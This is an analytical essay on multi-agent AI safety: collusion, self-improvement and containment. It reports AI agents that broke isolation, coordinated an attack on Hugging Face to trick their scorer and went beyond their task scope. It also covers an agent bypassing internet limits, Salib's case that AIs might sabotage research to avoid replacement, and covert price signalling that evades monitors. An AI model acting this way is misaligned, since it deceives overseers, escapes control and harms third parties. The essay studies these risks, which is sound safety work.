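Copies of the same weights tend to respond alike in the same situation, so each can predict the others by working out what it would do itself. This makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee compatible aims. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the metal that it bends into paper clips. A copy's goal would have the same wording but refer to the metal the copy bends, so the two would compete for metal. He expects such self-referential goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself.

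A shared training objective can unite agents with different weights, since a developer can reward a whole team for its joint result. But it is hard to tell which agent earned the reward. Ngo describes a difficulty from a 2017 paper by Peter Sunehag and colleagues. When one agent starts to learn a new skill, it may interfere with the others at first. The team's reward drops, and training discourages that agent from trying.

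The objective also doesn't settle what an agent pursues. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys. They rewarded it only for opening chests, but there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Copies of one agent will tend to go wrong in the same way, unlike agents trained separately on the same objective, which may each go wrong differently.

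Communication lets agents pool what they learn and divide up the work. It can also lead them to take on projects they would never have started alone. Ngo suggested limiting how much data they can send each other, because people may find it easier to follow messages in a standard language than the signals inside a single network. In a comment on his essay, Donald Hobson pointed out that a tight limit encourages agents to compress their messages, and well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone who can't decode them.

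A coordinator can unite agents that share no aims, just as a building contractor can combine the work of plumbers and electricians who have never met. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many others, but Tomašev and colleagues note that an AI coordinator could in principle deal with every agent directly. The messages would still add overhead, as the Google and MIT experiments found. This kind of unity also lasts only while the agents accept their assignments.

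Ngo thought a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AI of equal ability, because its members' goals would conflict. But he added that competition among members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. A collective can also improve by reorganising itself without changing any member's weights, which a single network cannot do.

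A group can adopt a plan that most of its members would reject. Tomašev and colleagues draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that groups can have aims distinct from those of their members. Suppose three agents will run an experiment only if it is both safe and useful, and they vote on each point separately. One agent thinks it is safe and useful, another thinks it is safe but useless, and the last thinks it is useful but unsafe. The votes for "safe" and "useful" both pass by two to one, so the group runs an experiment that two of the three agents would have refused.

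It isn't always clear how many agents there are. Hobson suggested imagining that someone cuts every cable between two sets of computers. If both sets carry on pursuing goals, they were two agents. The model that Anthropic's researchers spread across 15 television boxes would stop, so it was one agent. A thousand copies in different data centres would count as many agents, even if they all carried on with the same project.

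### Collusion between AIs that check each other

One proposal for controlling very capable AIs is to have them check each other's answers. A common objection is that they would collude against the people asking the questions. Drexler replied that collusion would be fragile and that designers could easily prevent it.

In his design, several different systems propose answers and several different critics look for faults, so any one critic can expose a deception. Each system is a fixed version that has no memory of earlier problems and receives only the information relevant to its task. He thought developers would have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway, because varied proposals and criticism produce better answers.

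The table lists the conditions he thought would disrupt collusion, and what happens to each if all the agents are copies of one model.

| Condition that disrupts collusion | If every agent is a copy of one model |
|---|---|
| Many actors would have to take part. | This loses most of its force, because extra copies add few independent decisions. |
| One defector is enough to ruin the plan. | Designers can still arrange this, but a lone defector is less likely. |
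| The actors have different histories and opposed objectives. | This fails for training history. Instructions can assign opposed roles, but the learned dispositions underneath are the same. |
| Each actor decides once and can't see most of what the others do. | Operators can still arrange this, but copies can partly predict what they can't see. |
| The actors don't all know the same facts about their situation. | Operators can still withhold facts, but an agent that knows the others are copies already knows a lot about them. |

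Suppose ten critics each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a deception. If they decide independently, all ten will stay silent less than 3 per cent of the time. If they are copies that see the same evidence and always respond alike, all ten will stay silent 70 per cent of the time, which is no better than one critic. Real copies would fall in between, because their instructions differ and their outputs vary at random.

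Drexler also considered a worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer from very little information that others like them exist, and decide to collude. He answered that systems this capable would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including critics with opposed objectives, and would see that deception was risky. That answer fails if the critics are all copies of the same model. Drexler specified diverse systems, so this doesn't refute his argument, but developers now often fill specialist roles by giving one model different instructions. A critic from another company would restore some diversity, though less if its developer had trained it on the first model's outputs.

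Tomašev and colleagues count shared origin as an advantage because it reduces misalignment within the group. Whether it benefits anyone else depends on what the group is doing. If copies of a model are repairing a hospital's booking software, less conflict means less wasted work. But if they are hiding a fault from the hospital, conflict would be useful because a member with different aims might report it. People often discover a fraud because one insider talks, and a group of copies of the fraudster is less likely to include a member who would.

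### The July 2026 incident

Drexler's argument assumes that operators can control what information each system receives. In July 2026, OpenAI lost that control over some of its agents.

The company had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the messages and from about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

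Many of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, which made much of their effort unnecessary.

All four sources of unity were probably present. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents often seemed to understand very terse messages from unfamiliar agents immediately, and Wijk and colleagues thought this might be because the models and their tasks were similar. An OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. The agents communicated through the message board.

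Some agents also became coordinators. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget. While the newcomer was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to it. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The agents developed conventions for claiming and vetoing work, but their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

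Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

This is strong evidence that separately running agents can organise a large project within days without a human telling them to. It can't show which source of unity mattered most, because nobody varied them one at a time. It suggests that copied weights aren't enough, since copies that never found the board had no way to join its projects. Copied weights may not be necessary either, because some copies of a second model took part, though both models came from the same company.

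The incident is much weaker evidence of lasting common goals. The agents had similar tasks, and a general way to trick the scorer would have helped all of them, so cooperation was in each one's interest, as it is in Ngo's collective. Self-interest also partly explains the apparent self-sacrifice. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, and told some of them that they had nothing to lose because they had already spoiled their own chances. But the investigators also found a general inclination to help "peers", which self-interest doesn't explain.

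Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. All eleven agents identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by then, and activity fell sharply. We therefore don't know whether the group would have stayed together after it had found a way to trick the scorer, or whether its members' interests had diverged. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. That suggests a recurring habit, but different groups of agents can share a habit without sharing a long-term plan.

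The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They warned that this may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

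### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

The agents in July needed to agree for only a few days. It is harder for a self-improving AI to keep pursuing one purpose, because each new version must have the same goals as the last.

Salib, a law professor, argues that this problem gives an AI reasons not to improve itself. He takes the usual argument that advanced AI threatens humans and applies it to an AI that is considering building a better one. A more capable system with different goals is dangerous to a less capable one, and nobody knows how to make sure that a new system has the intended goals. (He writes of AIs "fearing" this outcome, but means only that they would act as if they did.)

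Giving the new system the same training objective wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose people reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI never valued paper clips for their own sake, and it now has a stronger rival for the metal. The first AI couldn't easily pass on its real goals either, because they are spread across billions of weights in a form nobody can read.

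Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising this danger, improving AI, and giving a new AI the goals it chooses. Salib thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, and setting a new AI's goals is hardest, since nobody can do it yet. If AIs gain the abilities in order of difficulty, they will be able to improve themselves for some time before they can do so safely. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

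His paper discusses new models, retraining, exact copies and faster hardware, but not tools or scaffolds. The argument works only for changes that could alter the system's goals, so it is much stronger for some parts than for others.

| What changes | Could this alter the system's goals? | How far the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, such as a search engine | Hardly, unless the tool is itself a capable agent. | Barely |
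| The scaffold | Yes, if the change affects standing instructions or memory. A better file editor should make little difference. | To some changes, though the agent can read the new text before adopting it |
| Some of the weights | Yes, and nobody can fully predict how. | Strongly, and more so with more training |
| The whole model | Yes. The successor learns its goals afresh. | Fully |
| The number of copies | The learned goals stay the same, but self-referential goals would make the copies rivals. | Only if the goals are self-referential |
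| The speed of the chips | Probably not, since the weights stay the same. | Weakly, though Salib thinks a much faster system might develop new priorities |

In a shorter version of the paper, Salib explains why an AI that tries a change might not undo it if its goals shift. The changed AI would want to preserve its new goals and would have no reason to go back. But this matters only if the changed AI decides whether to go back. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, earlier agents remain in an archive that the agents can't edit, so a separate program could restore any of them.

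An AI that followed this reasoning could still improve its tools and most of its scaffold, use faster chips and perhaps run more copies. But it would avoid training a successor, even though that seems to offer the largest gains. If the AI were modular and its goals were confined to one part with a clean interface, it could improve everything else with little risk to those goals. Current systems come close to this separation for tools but not for skills, because the same weights hold both skills and goals.

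The opposing view is that an AI able to improve itself probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, takes this position and suggests that an AI might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. This would remove much of the obstacle, since an AI that could read its own goals might also be able to pass them on.

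Waiting could also be worse than taking the risk. Suppose a model expects its developer to replace it within months, and the replacement has a 10 per cent chance of sharing its goals. If the model could build a successor with a 50 per cent chance of sharing them, it would do better to go ahead. Salib also notes that AIs face replacement, but he treats this as a reason for them to obstruct human research. They might corrupt data or add faults to code. They might also coordinate more easily than people do, because there would be few of them at first and copies could predict each other. His scenario could therefore reduce the danger from self-improvement but add a danger of sabotage.

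At present, staff decide whether to train a successor, and models only help with the work. Salib accepts that people might push AI beyond human ability without any AI choosing to improve itself. His argument would apply to today's laboratories only if a model understood the larger project, had stable goals of its own, and acted on them by refusing the work or doing it badly.

### Whether one purpose can last

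An AI may lose its goals even if it tries to protect them by declining to improve itself. *God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that no agent can keep fixed values and remain a single agent indefinitely. The essay mainly disputes the idea that a singleton, a world order with one agency at the top, could hold the same values forever.

The essay observes that minds and states always contain divisions. A large agent needs specialised parts, and these develop interests of their own, as intelligence agencies and branches of the military do. Once the agent has no outside rival, nothing forces its parts to cooperate, and its data centres might eventually fight each other. Its values also depend on a picture of the world that its own success makes out of date. The essay's example is liberty, which was a clear idea in eighteenth-century America and is much less clear now.

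The essay also cites Gödel's theorems and related results, which suggest that no consistent reasoning system can fully model its own consequences. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, spent years looking for AI designs that would provably keep their goals. The essay takes their failure to find one as a sign that there may be none.

These are good reasons to doubt that any agent could stay united forever, but an agent could be dangerous without staying united for long. Palladium's essay concedes that minds and states are relatively unified while they pursue narrow, coordinated action against resistance. The alliance that won the Second World War broke up within a few years, but only after defeating its enemies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only days. A group of AIs that stayed united for only a few months might still do permanent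 damage or train a successor.

The comparison with states is also imperfect because a government can't staff every department with copies of one official. Software also has other ways to stay the same. Drexler observed that it is usually critical for a program to keep working as intended, and that separate security services can protect this while still allowing upgrades. An AI could use such a service to detect a change to any of its weights. This would not necessarily preserve the AI's purpose, since an unchanged system can behave differently when the world changes, as the example of liberty suggests.

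The mathematical results rule out certain kinds of proof. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic can't prove, as a general rule, that everything it proves is true. An agent that relied on such a system therefore couldn't prove that a successor using the same system would always reason correctly. But it could settle for good evidence, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does by using tests in place of Schmidhuber's proofs. The failure to find a provably stable design shows that the problem is hard, but not that it is impossible.

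However, evidence leaves room for errors, which accumulate with each new version. If each version has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the goals that matter, they have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving ten versions and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred. Faster self-improvement produces more versions in the same time, so the goals could drift sooner. The objection is therefore strongest against an AI that has rebuilt itself many times, and weakest against a group of copies that acts before any of them changes. Losing its original goals would not make an AI harmless, either. The Palladium essay predicts that advanced AI, if it works, will cause human extinction, and that its successors will go on competing with each other afterwards.

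## Containing and shutting down a system made of parts

If a group of AI agents stays together for only a week, anyone who wants to stop it has a week to notice it, decide what to do and act. Whether that is long enough depends on how many boundaries there are to watch and who controls the shutdown switches.

### One perimeter or many boundaries

A single program at a single site has one perimeter. Its owner controls which network connections cross it, who may enter the building and how much electricity comes in, and doesn't need to understand the program to do this. But containment depends entirely on that perimeter. There may be nothing inside it to slow the program down, and a program that gets out takes all its abilities with it.

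Each part of a modular system has its own boundary, and messages must constantly cross these boundaries for the system to work. Ten parts that can all exchange messages have 45 possible links between them, and a hundred parts have 4,950. An engineer in charge of the whole system can cut that number by sending all traffic through a few gateways. But if the model, the search engine and the database belong to three different companies, each company can guard only its own part.

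| | One program at one site | Many parts, one operator | Many parts, many operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a boundary | The site | The site and each interface inside it | Each operator's part and every link between companies |
| Who can see the traffic | The owner, at the perimeter | The operator, at every interface | Each operator, on its own links only |
| What one failure lets out | The whole system | Usually one part, unless others share the fault | Usually one part, with whatever accounts and data it holds |
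| Who can tighten the rules | The owner | The operator | Nobody alone |

An AI company's research systems belong in the middle column, where both kinds of boundary can fail. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first crossed the boundaries meant to keep them apart.

### What separate parts make easier

Much of the safety case for building AI from separate services is that people can test and limit each one. Drexler's services are fixed versions with limits on their time and resources, so test results remain relevant to every copy until the developer releases a new version. If version 12 misbehaves, the operator can go back to version 11. If a program rewrites itself every hour, a tester has only an hour to examine each version before it changes.

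Limits on time and resources can help even when tests have missed a problem. A translation service given one document and ten minutes of computing time has little opportunity to carry out a long plan, even if its training has left it inclined to do so. The limits help less if the service can save notes for its next run or start other services with their own budgets.

Separating development from use, as Drexler proposed, protects customers from untested changes, but it doesn't make development safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and that September another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during a training run.

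Parts that exchange messages in a fixed form can also leave a record. Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that anyone who alters an old entry has to alter all the later ones. An investigator could use it to trace a harmful result back through a chain of agents to the decision that started it. They suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible dealings between agents instead of an opaque process inside one model. This is reasonable for the messages, but each agent may still contain a model that is just as opaque.

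### What no checker can decide

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues proved that no program can determine in advance, for every AI, whether it would ever do harm. Limits and records matter more because such a program cannot exist. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

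1. Suppose that a checker always says correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* that only calculates. Write a new program that runs *T* and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs for ever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops. Turing proved that no program can reveal this for every *T*, so the checker can't exist.

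A perfect containment program would have to stop every harmful program and leave every harmless one alone. It would need the same impossible checker.

The proof covers programs of any structure, including a network of agents, because a single program can simulate a thousand agents exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite the result when they warn that strict containment may not be fully achievable for an individual agent, but the theorem gives no reason to think a group would be easier or harder to contain.

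The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which rules out a method that gives the right answer about every program. A cautious checker could still approve only the programs it can prove safe, though it would reject many harmless ones. The theorem also assumes that programs may run for ever with unlimited memory. If an operator stops every program after a million steps, a checker can run each one in isolation for that long and see what it does. Even without a time limit, a closed program with *n* bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. The memory argument has little practical use, because 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

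It is harder to check whether a program will cause harm than whether it will stop, because harm depends on the outside world. The damage an email does, for example, depends on who reads it, and a checker can't simulate the reader. Bounded checks work better on narrow questions, such as whether a program has opened a forbidden file, exceeded its computing budget or sent a message of the wrong form. Clean interfaces between parts make these questions easier to answer. Switching off the electricity doesn't require predicting what the program will do.

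### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Each part of a system can pass its checks while the system as a whole becomes dangerous. Some abilities appear only when parts are combined, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. Thirty parts form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three and 142,506 groups of five. Testers can't try them all, so they have to guess which ones matter.

This also complicates any rule that tightens containment once an AI reaches a certain level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such a rule. After OpenAI determined on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, it extended its monitoring to all of the model's tool-using work. OpenAI could do this because it owned the model and was testing it. A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, in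 which case nobody would know when to apply the stricter rules.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for what the network does. If a research agent, a coding agent and a payment agent each contribute a step to a fraud, each supplier can say that its step was ordinary. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which holds a company liable as a single legal entity, as a model for collectives of agents. But unlike a company, a group of agents that worked together for one afternoon may have no registered name and no assets that a court can seize.

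*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a group of agents can become harmful even though every member seems aligned when auditors examine it alone. The paper calls this agentic alignment drift. Its main example is collusion. In market experiments, agents built on language models have divided up products among themselves or reduced competition without being told to.

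Suppose two agents sell the same product, which costs them $6 to supply. Each day, a hundred customers buy from whichever agent is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At $10, each agent earns $200 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it takes all the customers and earns $300 that day, but the other matches the cut the next day and both then earn $150. Losing $50 a day wipes out the $100 gain in two days, so an agent that looks further ahead keeps its price at $10. An auditor examining either agent alone would find a seller that follows its instructions and never contacts its rival, even though customers pay far more than they would if the sellers competed.

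Agents can also coordinate deliberately. Pierucci and colleagues cite research on signals hidden in price patterns, timing or product descriptions, which look like ordinary business to a monitor.

One proposed remedy is a governance graph, a formal map of who may act, what overseers can observe, what each action costs and how overseers record and review evidence. It is meant to make following the rules each agent's best choice. In the pricing example, holding the price at $10 earns each agent up to $200 a day more than full competition would. If overseers catch this on one day in ten, the fine must exceed $2,000 to make holding the price unprofitable.

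The argument about collusion is sound, and it doesn't assume that agents have secret goals. It is less certain that fines would be an effective remedy. Fines influence firms because their owners want money, but a fine influences an agent only if the agent values what it would lose. Pierucci and colleagues argue in the same paper that models can develop goals their developers never intended, which makes it hard to know what penalty would work. A fine could still work through the agent's owner, who might replace the agent.

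### DeepMind's four layers

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that agents trade with each other inside a controlled market. Their proposal has four layers of defence because they expect no single measure to be enough. Pierucci and colleagues built on this proposal.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Set the rules for dealings between agents | Controlled connections to the outside, verified owners, automatic halts |
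| Safety of each agent | Admit only agents that meet a minimum standard | Certified resistance to attack, a separate sandbox for each agent, an external off switch |
| Monitoring | Notice what the rules failed to prevent | Live risk indicators, independent human overseers, searches for tightly connected groups |
| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

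The market rules would make misbehaviour expensive and slow its spread. Before taking on a task with serious consequences, an agent would have to pay a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Agents in a market for running code could call agents in a market for data only through a monitored gateway. If activity rose suspiciously fast, automatic circuit breakers would first raise costs for the agents involved or limit their rate of requests, and in the worst case pause everything non-essential. In an emergency, overseers could also disable tools for self-modification.

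Agents might learn to stay just below any threshold they knew about, so the monitoring layer would use some secret triggers and change them over time. Financial auditors use surprise in a similar way. Regulators would also try to prevent any group of agents from gathering enough computing power to resist correction.

The design's strength depends on whether its layers fail independently, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each of the four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and their failures are unrelated, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If a shared flaw lets one event in a hundred past every layer, the combined failure rate is at least a hundred times as high. Such flaws are plausible because the agents, the AI overseers and the monitoring software might all use the same model.

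### The price of insulation

The first rule of the proposed market is to insulate its agents. They would have no direct access to the open internet, real financial systems or critical infrastructure, and people would approve their actions before they took effect outside the market. Tomašev and colleagues call the main difficulty the leakage problem. The market is valuable only because its agents can affect the world, but each channel they use to do this is also a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour a partly open sandbox with a monitor on every channel.

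Human approval wouldn't scale well either. If agents proposed a million outside actions a day and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the market would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. A capable group of agents might also overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

Safety checks cost money, so an open market favours agents that skip them. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it monitors, according to Help Net Security. A company can require monitoring on all its own projects despite the cost, but a supplier that monitors its agents might lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful suppliers charge more. But buyers will pay extra only if they can judge the risk, which is often hard to estimate in advance.

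Somebody also has to run the market's registers, gateways and halts. Whoever captured these central parts, whether a powerful group of people or the patchwork AGI itself, could disable the safeguards or turn them against others. A more basic problem is that agents already work on the open internet. The people running an insulated market would have to persuade the agents' owners to move them in, or governments would have to force the owners to do so. Many of the proposed measures still need development, according to the paper, so there is little evidence about how they would work together.

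### Thousands of copies in one company's data centres

Suppose ten thousand copies of a model are running in one company's data centres and some of them start doing things nobody asked for. The company can stop them by switching off the power, the network or the serving software. Cutting the power also stops everything else on those machines. Stopping the serving software is usually better, since no copy can produce any output without it. The company would be unable to stop a copy only if its weights had got onto outside machines.

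OpenAI had to use this kind of control in September 2026. An agent in a training run was supposed to have no access to the live internet, but on 20 September it got answers from an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company strengthened its security after the attack on Hugging Face.

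OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. It also abandoned the training of the model involved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connects the decision with a separate disclosure OpenAI had made hours earlier, on 25 September. The company said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites.

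This was OpenAI's second halt in three months, and the company said it expected to "hit pause" again. During the summer, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

The September pause lasted only 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. An 11-day pause ending on 1 October fits a start on 20 September, the day of the incident. Training resumed only about six days after the public learned of the wider pause.

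Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws and configuration errors, and OpenAI made repairs. The company then gave the limited assurance that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

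The pause shows that one operator can halt its most capable systems across a whole company and restart them. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because OpenAI had days to decide whether to pause. On 20 September the company knew where the agent was running and had the means to stop it, but the automatic stop failed and staff were slow to step in.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a remedy, a central system that tracks research work using the company's models and can stop it. Each job gets an identifying number, and before producing output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* notes that the job doesn't have to obey a shutdown instruction. Output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order. It also ends if Control Room breaks down, so a fault in the safety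 system interrupts research instead of letting it continue without oversight.

An agent that takes one action every ten seconds can take 900 in two and a half hours but only three or four in 35 seconds. However, the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders a stop. Under the rules that Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work, so an hour could pass before anyone used the switch.

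CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the rest of a job may continue running without the model, and that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system. Control Room switches off the model's output, so operators may have to stop the surrounding ordinary software separately. A shutdown also cannot undo what agents have already done elsewhere. In one of the summer incidents, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it on another website. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

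A company that can stop its models may choose not to. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that by 24 November neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt to releases, although staff at both companies described unreleased models as harder to control. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety criteria but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

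### A market of agents from many suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent hires a research agent from a second company. The research agent buys data from a third company's agent and hires a coding agent from a fourth. The purchasing and research agents use a model hosted by a fifth company, the data agent uses one hosted by a sixth, and the coding agent runs open weights on its owner's machines. If the four agents together start doing harm, several parties can stop some of it.

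| Who acts | What they can switch off | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Its purchasing agent and its payments | The other three agents, until they finish or run out of money |
| Another supplier | Its own agent | The rest of the group, which may hire a replacement |
| The fifth company | The model behind two of the agents | The data agent and the coding agent |
| A data centre or electricity company | The machines it serves | Agents running elsewhere |
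| A government | Any of these within its territory | Agents and machines abroad |

The manufacturer may not know that the data and coding agents exist. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task that an agent starts or delegates, so that authorised overseers can stop the whole chain. They also want a safe way to resume the work in case of a false alarm. If overseers can restart work easily, they may be more willing to stop it when they are unsure.

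Control Room's principle that work stops without permission could also help here. Suppose each agent had to renew its permission every minute with whoever hired it. If the manufacturer stopped its purchasing agent, the research agent would stop within a minute, and the data and coding agents within another minute. But this would work only if every operator enforced the rule, and the coding agent's owner could ignore it without asking anyone.

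Markets are also good at replacing suppliers that fail. If the data agent goes offline, the research agent can hire another, perhaps within seconds. This helps customers when a supplier fails, but it makes a deliberate shutdown harder because someone has to stop the replacements too.

The companies that host the most capable models have the most control, since they could stop much of the market by refusing requests. Refusing all requests would also cut off uninvolved customers, such as hospitals and banks, so a company might hesitate until the harm was obvious. Blocking particular accounts would do less damage, but the company would first have to identify the group's accounts. Hosting companies would also have less control as open-weight models became good enough to replace theirs.
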